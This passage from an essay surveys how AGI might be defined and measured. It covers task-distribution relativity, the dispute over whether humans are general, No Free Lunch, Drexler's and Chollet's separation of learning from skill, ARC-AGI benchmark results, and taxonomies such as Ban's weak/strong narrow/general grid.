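Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that this choice is unavoidable. He treats AGI as a relation between a system, a family of tasks, a probability distribution that determines how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance and a budget of resources. A system has enough breadth if the tasks it does to the required standard make up at least a set share of the distribution, such as 90 percent. Majumdar adds eight conditions, including that experience with some tasks should help with others. He concludes that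 "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the distribution.

Suppose a system must succeed on 90 percent of tasks to count as broad, and it can do 95 percent of office tasks and 20 percent of household repairs. It meets the threshold if all the tasks are office tasks. If half are repairs, it succeeds on 57.5 percent and falls far short. To reach 90 percent, office work would have to make up at least about 93 percent of the tasks.

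Majumdar's formal proof that the verdict can change is less interesting than it sounds because it compares two extremes, a distribution made up entirely of a task that the system does well and one made up entirely of a task that it does badly. He states that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can make a system lose its status as AGI, but his theorem covers only changes larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. If the definition allows 5 percent failures and the system never fails in practice, moving 1 percent of the weight to a task that it can't do doesn't change the verdict.

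Any measure of breadth depends on how tasks are weighted, and this includes universal intelligence, which uses one particular set of weights. But if one system does at least as well as another on every task, its average score will be at least as high whatever the weights. Claude Fable 5.2 is better than GPT-2 at nearly everything that either can do, so it will rank higher under almost any sensible choice of tasks. The choice matters for pairs such as AlphaFold 2 and Gato, where each does things that the other can't. It also matters for drawing a line between narrow and general systems, as Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI does by putting them in separate columns.

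Requiring a system to do well on average under every possible distribution of tasks, instead of choosing one distribution, doesn't help. Majumdar shows that the system's score is then its score on its worst task, and by that standard no human is general.

### Are humans general?

Some researchers think no human is general by any reasonable standard. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that people's sense of being general is "simply an illusion". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his remarks and the public reply from Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors made the case at length and urged the field to replace AGI as a goal with what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence.

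Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, begin by arguing that it is circular to call humans general, because people define generality by what humans can do. They add that evolution equipped humans for survival in the physical world, and that people overlook what they can't do because they seldom have reason to try it.

Goldfeder and colleagues use chess as their main example. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the best human player ever, but ordinary computers now play far better, and writing such a program is not especially difficult. They infer that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. LeCun's explanation is that people don't have enough memory to search many possible lines of play.

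*On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes an earlier, stranger example from LeCun. About a million nerve fibers run from each eye to the brain, and LeCun imagines a device that shuffles them into a random but fixed order. All the information still arrives, but signals from neighboring points in the scene no longer arrive side by side. LeCun is confident that the brain would never learn to see as well with the device as without it, even if a surgeon installed it in infancy. Yampolskiy adds tasks that narrow AI systems already do and people can't, such as judging from a picture of the retina whether someone smokes.

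Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, but argued that the brain's architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, because brains are approximate Turing machines (idealized computers with unlimited memory). In response to the chess example, he said that people invented chess, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

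Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing the two ideas, arguing that humans have neither kind of intelligence. They argue that even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, which they don't think is obvious, people have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

The rejoinder is persuasive about Turing machines, because being able to run every program is different from being able to find the right one. A laptop can compute anything computable, given enough time and memory, but nobody considers it generally intelligent. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper could also carry out Deep Blue's search by hand, but at one position a second, they would need between three and six years to do what the machine did in one second.

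Chess is poor evidence that people lack breadth. It shows that human performance is low compared with what is possible, but most people can learn to play a reasonable game, along with a great many other skills. Human breadth is very wide if the standard is ordinary competence, and narrower if the standard is beating the best machine, because people then fail at chess, Go and arithmetic. The shuffled nerve, though only a thought experiment, is better evidence because it describes something that people might be unable to learn well however long they practiced.

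Much of the remaining disagreement is about words. The LessWrong discussion *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* points out that LeCun expects machines eventually to surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, and that most people would call this AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that the name of a field's goal matters, because a field that treats humans as the model of generality may aim only to imitate them.

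### What the No Free Lunch theorem shows

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, a mathematical result that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem covers methods that search for the best solution to a problem, and there are similar results for learning. It shows that all methods do equally well on average across all possible problems, if each problem counts equally. A method that beats random guessing on some problems must therefore do worse than guessing on others.

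For example, suppose a learner sees the digits 0, 0, 0 and has to predict the next one, which can be 0 or 1. If every sequence of four such digits is equally likely, 0000 is as likely as 0001, so the first three digits don't help the learner predict the fourth. A learner who expects the pattern to continue and one who expects it to break are each right half the time.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that all problems count equally. Nearly all problems in such a collection have no pattern, so no learner could do well on them. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* argues against human generality on the grounds that people would be hopeless at predicting a randomly chosen complicated Turing machine. A commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could predict one.

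In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, the AI researcher François Chollet notes that the tasks that matter in our universe are not a uniform sample of all possible problems, because the laws of physics make it a specialized environment. Yampolskiy also cites Lin and colleagues, who argue that neural networks succeed partly because physical laws tend to produce simple patterns, such as the tendency of nearby things to affect each other. Legg and Hutter similarly reply that their measure, universal intelligence, gives more weight to simple environments, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

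The theorem does establish that a learner needs assumptions that suit its problems. The brain's wiring relies on neighboring signals belonging together, which helps with ordinary vision but hurts when the nerve is shuffled. A learner that made no assumption about neighbors would find ordinary and shuffled signals equally hard, but it would probably need far more examples to learn ordinary vision than the brain does.

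Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy will do better if it concentrates on a few tasks than if it spreads its energy over infinitely many, since each task's share would approach zero. They assume that every task needs its own share, but tasks with a common structure don't. A child who learns long multiplication can solve endlessly many problems with one method, and GPT-2 learned some translation while being trained to predict English web pages.

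A specialized system can still have an advantage. With the same amount of computing, a system devoted to protein shapes may well do better at that task than one that also has to write poetry. How much a general system loses depends on how much its tasks have in common, which researchers have to find out by building and testing systems.

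## Learning ability as something separate from skill

Most counts of tasks record what a system can already do, but don't show how it would handle a job that nobody had prepared it for. Eric Drexler, who argued that many specialized services could together provide superhuman abilities, complained in 2019 that the usual definitions of superintelligence have the same gap, because they describe what a system can do once it has learned and include little about how it learns.

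### Drexler's argument

Drexler begins with the wording of definitions of superintelligence. I. J. Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and Bostrom's definitions also compare what a machine can do with what a very able adult can do.

People also call a child intelligent for learning quickly, even if she can't do much yet. An expert counts as intelligent because of what she can do, whether or not she is still learning new skills. This ambiguity is mostly harmless with people, since every expert once had to learn her trade.

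Drexler argues that competence and learning are separable in machines, and that engineers routinely separate them. A developer can release a fixed version of a program that still does its work. A game-playing system trained by reinforcement learning needs a reward signal during training, but afterward it plays just as well without one. A computer can also gain another computer's skill by copying a file, whereas a person has to study to acquire a colleague's skill.

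Drexler thinks even a person could be competent without being able to learn. If a drug stopped a brilliant scientist from forming long-term memories, her colleagues would still recognize her intelligence. Something similar happened to Henry Molaison, who lost most of his ability to form new memories after brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953. He could still hold a conversation and scored above average on an intelligence test, but he did not recognize researchers who had worked with him for years.

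Drexler concludes that a machine could outdo every human expert while learning nothing, and that such a machine would not be the superintelligence most people picture. His concern is safety. Someone who assumes that a very capable system must also learn will expect it to keep changing, perhaps unpredictably. Engineers can test a fixed system and know that its copies will be identical, although even a fixed network may respond to unfamiliar input in surprising ways.

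Defenders of Good and Bostrom can reasonably reply that learning is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people in all such activities would also surpass them at learning Portuguese or a new branch of mathematics. Bostrom's 1998 definition also mentions scientific creativity, and a scientist who could not learn from earlier results would make little progress.

Drexler treats learning as one more service. A system can develop a new capability by building a different system that has it, without changing itself. For example, if someone asks a model with fixed weights to play an unfamiliar game, the model could write a program that plays it.

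The reply works against Drexler's reading of Good, since "all" intellectual activities must include learning. But it does not show that the machine has to change itself in order to learn, and Drexler's point about safety requires only that it doesn't have to. His objection is stronger against looser definitions. Müller and Bostrom's "high-level machine intelligence" requires only that a machine can do most human jobs as well as a typical person. A fixed machine could meet that definition on the day of its release and then fall behind as the jobs changed.

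### Chollet's measure

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, turned the distinction into a formula in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The paper traces two ideas of intelligence through the history of AI. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, defined AI in 1968 as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. John McCarthy, another founder, had in mind machines that could do tasks they had neither seen nor been prepared for. A chess program meets Minsky's standard but not McCarthy's.

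Chollet thinks researchers mostly tested for Minsky's kind of success and were misled because skill is evidence of a general ability to learn only in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used that ability and would probably have been good at learning other things. Engineers can give a program skill without it, or "buy" skill, in Chollet's word, by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data.

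Chollet also uses this distinction to answer an old complaint from AI researchers, that critics stop calling something intelligent as soon as a machine can do it. He partly agrees with the critics, arguing that the intelligence a chess program displays is that of the people who created it.

He grades systems by how far they can go beyond what they have met before:

- *Local generalization* means handling new examples of a known task. A program that tells cats from dogs can label a photograph it has never seen.
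- *Broad generalization* means coping with situations that the designers did not foresee, within a wide family of tasks. A household robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would have it.
- *Extreme generalization* means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet's example is people.

A pocket calculator falls below the scale, since its engineers provided for every possible input. AlphaFold 2 generalizes locally. It can predict the shape of a protein that was not in its training data, but it works only on proteins.

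Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is:

I = Avg_T [ ω · θ · Σ_C p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

The average runs over a chosen range of tasks T, and the other terms have these meanings:

- θ is the level of skill that the system has to reach on the task.
- ω is a weight for how much the task matters, which also makes skill on different tasks comparable.
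- C is a curriculum, meaning a particular course of experience from which the system learns the task to the required level, and p(C) is the probability of that curriculum.
- GD, *generalization difficulty*, is the share of the solution that the system could not get from the best solution to its training examples. It is zero if training covers everything in the test.
- P, *priors*, is the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts learning.
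- E, *experience*, is the relevant information that the system receives while learning, counting only what is new to it.

High skill raises the score, especially if the test differs a lot from the training. Built-in knowledge and long practice lower it.

Suppose three systems learn the same job to the same standard. A and C practice for 10 hours, and B practices for 10,000. The engineers gave A and B initial knowledge worth 10 hours of practice, but gave C knowledge worth 5,000 hours. Each system has a single curriculum, ω and θ equal to 1, and a generalization difficulty of 0.5.

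| System | Priors | Practice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Worth 10 hours | 10 hours | 0.5 / 20 = 0.025 |
| B | Worth 10 hours | 10,000 hours | 0.5 / 10,010 ≈ 0.00005 |
| C | Worth 5,000 hours | 10 hours | 0.5 / 5,010 ≈ 0.0001 |

All three systems would rate the same on a test of their finished skill, and A and C would also rate the same on practice time. On Chollet's measure, A scores about 500 times as high as B, but C scores only about twice as high as B because C's quick start was mostly the work of its engineers.

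Hours are a crude measure of experience. Chollet counts information, so an hour that repeats what a system already knows adds nothing to E, and the true gap between A and B might be smaller. His quantities depend on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them, or Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, exactly for a real system. Someone also has to choose the tasks and their weights, as with every measure of breadth.

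Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when people only want a specified task done. A biologist who needs the shape of a protein has no reason to care how many examples AlphaFold 2 needed to learn from. Learning ability matters more to a buyer whose work will change next year.

### The trained model or the process that made it

The formula scores a "system". For a neural network, that could mean either the trained network or the process that trained it, and the conclusion can reverse depending on which one is scored.

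AlphaZero's finished chess network plays better than any person but no longer learns, so it ranks with the calculator on learning ability. The training process ranks much higher because it started with no skill, only the rules, and reached champion-level play in three different games.

How far above depends on whether one measures training by time or by the number of games. AlphaZero trained for less than eight hours, but thousands of specialized chips let it play 44 million practice games of chess in that time. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play 182,500, or about one for every 240 of AlphaZero's. Chollet's E measures experience, so it would count the games, and by that measure AlphaZero learned slowly.

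How well a language model learns depends on whether we assess the finished network or the process that trained it. The finished network learns well, at least for the length of a conversation, and can pick up a private code from five examples. The training process uses a great deal of data. GPT-2, tiny by current standards, learned from eight million web pages, which would take someone 76 years to read at one page every five minutes without sleeping.

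| What is being rated | Skill | Learning ability |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's chess network | Above any person, at one game | None |
| AlphaZero's training process | None before training | Three games, with a huge amount of play for each |
| A frontier language model | High on many tasks | Quick within a conversation |
| Its training process | None before training | Very wide, with far more text than anyone could read |

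People can be compared with either a trained model or the process that trains it, but neither choice is neutral, because a person combines both. One view is that training text should count as a language model's experience, just as years of school count as a person's. By that measure, language models are poor learners that have been trained on a great deal of text.

The opposing view compares training to evolution, which shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years and is not counted as part of a child's learning. On that view, only learning after training should count, and the models look impressive. Neither comparison is quite right, because evolution did not teach anyone French grammar or the boiling point of ethanol, but a newborn's brain is not blank. Chollet's formula counts the knowledge in a finished model as priors, so a model that learns a game in minutes may still get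 a modest score.

Choosing whether to rate the finished model or the process that produces it is easier for practical purposes. Someone buying a product should rate the finished model, since that is what they will use. Someone forecasting what AI companies will be able to build next year should look mainly at the process. Goldfeder and colleagues measure Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence by speed of adaptation, so they also have to specify what is adapting.

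### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

Along with the formula, Chollet published a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the same rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair. The rule might be to fill every enclosed shape, or to slide each object to the right until it hits something. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Because every puzzle has a different rule, practicing on old ones is of limited help. Chollet also tried to require only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as how to count and what an object is.

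Human scores on the ARC puzzles depend a good deal on who is tested, as the figures collected in the post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* show. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent, and between them solved every one. But 1,729 workers recruited online averaged 64 percent on the public evaluation puzzles. Ten workers tried each of those puzzles, and 99 percent of the puzzles were solved by at least one worker. A program that scored 80 percent would do better than the average worker but worse than either of the two testers.

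For the harder ARC-AGI-2, the organizers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 percent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the results released on December 4, 2026, Yi-Chia Chen's system reached 91.25 percent and three other teams passed 85 percent.

Some much smaller systems come closer to what the formula rewards. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network trained from scratch for an hour and a half on a single graphics card, using about a thousand puzzles and no other data. The network solved 44 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and scored 7 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Frontier models score far higher, but with vastly more experience. Vakde's network did have a built-in way of representing positions on a grid, which is also a prior.

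ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the benchmark's static puzzles with games. At each step the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and a list of permitted actions. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the actions do or how to win. The player has to find out by trying things.

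The score counts actions, so it is unusually close to Chollet's idea of experience. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, had about 500 members of the public play the games for the first time, then calculated the median number of actions for each level among the people who completed it. A system gets 100 percent only if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than that level's median.

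Early scores on ARC-AGI-3 were very low. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent in July. Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2 percent and solved five games that no model had solved before, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

By December these figures were thoroughly out of date. Faisal gives the latest scores for three frontier models under two test setups:

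| Model | Standard setup | Provider's own setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

This kind of setup, called a harness, is the software that shows the game to the model and sends the model's moves back. The standard harness lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write down. The provider's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses older parts of a long session so that they still fit in the model's context window.

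In the standard setup, a model works from notes without access to its earlier reasoning, a little like Henry Molaison, who couldn't form new lasting memories. The same network gains about 30 points when its reasoning is kept. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect in July. In one game, no frontier model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. ARC Prize now reports scores both with and without retained reasoning.

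The most detailed comparison with people is for GPT-6 Astra, the September predecessor of GPT-6.2. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average, in the provider's setup. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after machines could win the games. Instead, once a frontier model has worked out how a game operates, it generally needs about as few actions as a person does.

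It was much less economical with money. Astra's best run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human players $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses for finishing. The Astra run cost as much as nearly 1,500 such attempts. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a player's brain used in a whole session would cost 0.6 cents if bought as electricity. In the standard setup, Astra cost less with its reasoning at the maximum ($26,098) than with it switched off ($49,791), probably because it made fewer wasted moves.

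### What the scores measure

A perfect score shows that a trained model, with suitable software around it, can learn the rules of a small unfamiliar game from less play than most people need. This is learning ability in the ordinary sense, and a year earlier people could reasonably have doubted that a language model had it.

The scores don't account for experience gained before the game began. The human players had a lifetime of it, some perhaps with video games. The models had their training data, and a company that wants a high score can train its model on thousands of invented games of the same sort. ARC Prize scores models on unpublished games, which prevents memorizing but not practice on similar games. Chollet's formula would count such practice as part of the finished model's priors and lower the model's rating, whereas the published score would rise.

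Zeng and colleagues give some evidence that special practice isn't the whole explanation. Their harness, Schema, has a model write a program that describes how each game works, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan its moves. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 percent on the public games, compared with 13.33 percent in the official setup. The researchers did not change the model's weights, so the network must already have been capable of most of the reasoning the games require.

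But part of the credit belongs to the people who designed Schema. They knew that the games reward forming and testing hypotheses, and they built that method into the software. The same kind of contribution separates system C from system A in the worked example. A score for a model in a harness measures the two together, and the model might have shown more or less ability in a different harness.

The strongest models now do some of this work themselves. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, the model wrote new tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat after it had met the guards, and a third to predict where patrols would move. It also used a program to check its predictions against what happened. Drexler's idea of a fixed system that gains abilities by building other systems was fairly abstract in 2019, but it describes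 this behavior quite well.

The games are also limited. Their rules never change and involve no chance, and each game has a definite goal. Learning to manage a restaurant differs in all three ways and takes longer. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and it does not regard a perfect score as proof of AGI. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, is planned for early 2027 and will assess the ability to come up with new ideas.

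### Learning that lasts

ARC-AGI-3 measures learning within a game. The model that scored 100 percent has the same weights after the last game as before the first, whereas a person who has played fifty puzzle games is usually better at the fifty-first. Progress has been less dramatic in continual learning, where what is learned lasts beyond the task.

The usual substitute is to keep written notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the best systems in this year's competition, which scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. It runs on a single processor with no internet connection. The agent tests guesses about the rules with short bursts of moves, then saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files. It can still read these files after the earlier part of the session no longer fits in the model's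 context window.

The network is not trained on the test games. In one version, the software replaces the network's weights six hours into the run, but the new weights come from training that Frieder did beforehand. A system's weights can therefore change during a task without the system learning anything from it.

Whether files count as continual learning is partly a matter of definition, but they have practical advantages over changes to the weights. People can read and correct a file, and a thousand other agents can use it at once. A new employee with a good manual can be useful on the first day. Files also avoid the forgetting common in neural networks, since adding a page doesn't damage the other pages.

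A manual can hold only what someone can put into words or code. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient looks wrong before being able to say why, and that would be hard to pass on in a note. The model also has to find the right page and reread it every time, which becomes slower and less reliable as the manual grows. The competition's first-place paper, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, presents a method for this problem. As Faisal describes it, the model gets a complete record of what it has seen and done, and searches that record with code.

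Changing a model's weights after deployment works, but the clearest successes are narrow. The Bosch models that Feuerriegel studied only predicted maintenance needs. Vakde's network also learns while in use, by training on the puzzles it is about to solve (with the answers hidden), but it handles only one kind of puzzle.

Even if the technical problem of forgetting were solved, a developer would still have good reasons not to let a general model learn from its users. Millions of people would be teaching it at once, some of them sharing private information and some acting with bad intentions. The developer's safety tests would also apply only to the model as it was on the day of testing.

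Drexler proposed an arrangement that avoids most of this, and current practice is close to it. Many copies of a fixed system do the work, the developer pools what it can learn from their experience, and a central team trains and tests an improved version before releasing it. Anthropic's numbered releases of Fable follow this pattern at least outwardly, since each release is a fixed model.

Frequent releases can make a product seem to the customer as if it keeps learning. But they are a poor substitute for learning when the necessary knowledge is local. A new hire gradually finds out which supplier always delivers late and which partner hates long emails, and no developer will include those details in the next version.

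## Grids that cross breadth with learning

A grid can give learning ability and breadth separate axes, which distinguishes a machine with many fixed skills from one that can learn new skills. An amateur made such a grid in 2017 to sort AI systems, and four researchers, including Yann LeCun, made another in 2026 to sort definitions of AGI.

### Ban's four cells

Most writers use "weak AI" for narrow AI and "strong AI" for general AI. Ban (2017), in *Types of Artificial Intelligence*, used the two pairs of words as independent labels. Yuli Ban, who claims no expertise in AI, wrote the essay as a guest piece for Future Timeline, a website about the future. Ban wanted a term for "less-narrow AI", meaning software more general than Apple's voice assistant Siri but well short of HAL 9000, the thinking computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Combining the labels gives four cells:

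- *Weak narrow AI* does one thing well and cannot get better at it unless a programmer updates it. Ban's example is a one-dollar calculator.
- *Strong narrow AI* also does one thing well, but it can learn to do it better. Ban put Siri, Alexa and the more advanced game-playing programs here.
- *Weak general AI* can learn many things, including some that nobody programmed it to learn. Ban thought it might be about as intelligent as a worm or a mouse, though it could beat people at some tasks.
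- *Strong general AI* can learn anything and is as intellectually capable as a healthy person. Ban knew of no example.

Superintelligence, beyond the abilities of any human, sits on top as a fifth category.

Ban sees nothing wrong with a system being in the lowest cell. A superintelligent calculator would still do sums, and Ban compares running a word processor on a superintelligence to lighting a campfire with the Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear weapon ever tested.

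### Cakes and brownies

Ban uses a kitchen example to separate strong narrow AI from weak general AI. Someone asks a virtual assistant how to bake a cake. The assistant learns about baking from the internet, but it works out the steps and their order itself instead of copying an article. The person then asks for brownies. If the assistant has to learn everything again, it is strong narrow AI. If it reuses what it worked out about cakes and adjusts the rest, it is weak general AI.

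Researchers call this reuse *transfer*, and they can measure it. Suppose a system needs 1,000 practice attempts to learn to bake brownies from nothing, but only 200 if it has already learned to bake cakes. Learning cakes first cuts the attempts needed for brownies by 80 percent. If the system still needed 1,000 attempts after learning cakes, it would show no transfer, and if it needed 1,500, it would show negative transfer, because what it learned from cakes interfered with learning brownies.

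The example doesn't specify how different the two tasks have to be. Ban deliberately chose a similar pair, and contrasts it with going from the Atari game Breakout to climbing Mount Everest. But a system could apply what it learned from making cakes to making brownies and still fail at making soup. Since transfer is a matter of degree, anyone using the test has to decide how much transfer, and between how different tasks, makes a system general.

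AlphaZero does not carry over what it learns even between similar games, because DeepMind trained a new network for shogi instead of building on the one that had learned chess. When DeepMind fine-tuned Gato on tasks left out of its original training, that training helped with most of them but not with an Atari boxing game.

The original test doesn't work for current language models. Their training text contains many brownie recipes, so a good answer wouldn't show that a model had applied anything it had learned about cakes. The ARC-AGI puzzles and games are better tests of transfer because their rules are unfamiliar.

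### Two meanings of "strong"

The main flaw in Ban's grid is that its vertical axis changes meaning from one column to the other.

| | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Cannot learn | Learns, but is below human level overall |
| Strong | Learns | Learns, and is at human level |

"Strong" refers to learning ability in the narrow column but to performance in the general column, where every system can learn. Among narrow systems, Deep Blue counts as weak even though it beat the world chess champion, because only its engineers could improve it. A spam filter that misses half the junk mail counts as strong if it improves with feedback.

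The grid also has no cell for a machine that has many skills but cannot learn, such as Eric Drexler's imagined fixed system that outdoes every human expert. Treating breadth, learning and performance as separate yes-or-no properties would give eight combinations. Ban's four cells cover six of them, because each narrow cell includes both good and bad performers. The missing two are broad systems that can't learn, split into good and bad performers. Ban also adds a fourth property, self-improvement, by describing weak general AI as unable to enhance itself in any meaningful way.

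Another difficulty is that Ban ties each cell to particular techniques. Simple computation gives weak narrow AI, and machine learning with individual neural networks gives strong narrow AI. Weak general AI requires a long list of methods, including reinforcement learning and "spiked recurrent progressive neural networks", which Ban calls buzzwords. Strong general AI adds a body and a "master" network, and superintelligence adds recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves itself and uses its new abilities to improve further.

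Ban's list of techniques was soon out of date. Four months after the essay appeared, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind GPT-2 and later language models. GPT-2 used almost nothing on Ban's list for weak general AI. By technique, it is strong narrow AI because it is an individual neural network, but its limited ability to translate and summarize looks more like weak general AI. Gato is also a transformer, and AlphaFold 2 uses closely related methods, so one family of techniques can produce systems that belong in different cells.

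### Would the first strong general AI be superintelligent?

Ban argues that the first strong general AI will also be the first superintelligence, because its bodies would make it superior to a human even if its intellect were only human-level. A human-level mind inside a rock would be at a disadvantage to a person because it could not act. An AI, however, could have millions of bodies of many shapes, while a person has only one, with muscles that limit its speed.

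The argument shows that such a machine could get more done, which is different from having a greater intellect. It also conflicts with Ban's own account of superintelligence as something beyond human intellect "no matter how many brains you get". A million copies of an average accountant could do a huge amount of accounting but could not do what the mathematician Leonhard Euler did. And if superintelligence requires recursive self-improvement, a strong general AI without it would not be superintelligent.

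The copies would also need computers. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, counting better chips, more spending on chips and more efficient software. If a developer's computing power grows at that rate and its first human-level system uses all of it, the developer will need six years to run a million copies. If the system uses only a millionth, the developer can run a million copies on the first day.

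Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, treat the step from AGI to superintelligence as an open question. They describe superintelligence as more capable than large organizations of people. A system could reach it by becoming larger, by using a new kind of AI, by recursive improvement, or by joining a large collective of AI agents. The last route is the closest to Ban's millions of bodies. They think bottlenecks could slow any of these routes, but nobody yet knows by how much.

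### Ban's revisions

Ban returned to the subject in 2020 because GPT-2 and MuZero seemed too general to be narrow AI and far too limited to be AGI. Ban adopted a name that someone else had suggested, *artificial expert intelligence* (AXI), for systems that can learn across a cluster of related tasks but can't do everything. Human experts likewise know a small group of fields and can explain how they connect. Ban hoped the category would also correct what Ban calls the AGI Fallacy, the habit of assuming that impressive new abilities cannot come before AGI.

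The new category drops the word "strong" and so avoids its double meaning. It fits GPT-2 fairly well, since the one job of continuing a text includes writing stories, poems and scripts. MuZero fits less well. Ban counted its more than 50 games as a cluster but acknowledged that it probably needed retraining for each one, which produced a separate network every time. Gato, which came two years later, fits much better because a single network does all its tasks.

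After chatbots came into wide use, Ban divided generality into capability and function. A system has general *capability* if it can do many different things. It has general *function* if it can also keep learning new kinds of skill and handle unplanned events. In Ban's example, a factory arm picks widgets off a conveyor belt until one rolls under a table. A scripted arm keeps grabbing at the air, whereas a system with general function would look for the widget, work out how to retrieve it and go back to work. Ban considers Gato and today's chatbots general in capability but narrow in function, and reserves "AGI" for systems that are general in both.

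This gives learning a clearer place than it had in 2017, but it combines learning with coping with unexpected situations, and a system could do one without the other. A robot could retrieve every fallen widget and remember nothing the next day, while another could learn a new trade permanently and still freeze when a customer hands it a crushed tomato with no barcode. Ban also expects an AGI to handle every task in every job, which no person can do.

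Some of Ban's evidence that current models lack general function is out of date. Ban had not seen a coding program that could find and fix its mistakes without a person pointing them out, but GPT-6 Astra, for example, checked its own predictions in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

Ban has also moved away from the claim that superintelligence arrives all at once. The revised scheme distinguishes *quantitative* superintelligence, a mind with roughly human abilities running at machine speed, from *qualitative* superintelligence, an entirely different kind of mind. These are close to Bostrom's speed and quality superintelligence. The first AGI could have quantitative superintelligence from the start without ever reaching the qualitative kind.

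### Other proposals for the middle

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticized Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI for treating systems as either narrow or general, with nothing in between. They proposed five levels for AI agents, based on the range of tasks an agent has mastered. These levels divide Ban's middle region more finely, but they don't measure learning ability.

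*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) defines the missing stage by adaptation. A *hyperparameter* is a setting that a person chooses for a machine learning system, such as the number of layers in a network or how far each training step should change its weights. In Kriuk's scheme, narrow systems have many hyperparameters. Automated systems use other programs to tune theirs, but those programs have hyperparameters of their own. Adaptive systems have none and still perform well on a diverse set of tasks, and general systems also form their own goals. Kriuk accepts that every system today has hyperparameters.

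The advantage of this definition is that people can count hyperparameters, at least roughly. Kriuk estimates that a typical applied project involves 50 or more such decisions, and sometimes several hundred. The count is less convincing for language models. Kriuk treats the choice of a prompt template as another hyperparameter, and concludes that these models have moved human work instead of removing it. But a manager who explains a job to a new employee also has to choose the words, and nobody takes this as a sign that the employee can't adapt.

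Kriuk also objects that a transformer with 70 billion parameters can't change its structure, so it remains a transformer even when a decision tree (a branching series of simple questions) would suit the problem. However, it can write and run a program that builds a decision tree, which is the approach Drexler described for fixed systems.

### The learn-or-do map

LeCun and three co-authors drew their map as part of an argument that the field should give up AGI as its goal. Goldfeder and colleagues collected well-known definitions of AGI and similar goals and arranged them by two questions. One is whether the AI must be able to *do* tasks as it comes or be able to *learn* to do them. The other is the scope of the tasks, for which they list four answers:

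1. anything
2. anything important
3. anything humans can do
4. anything humans can do that is important

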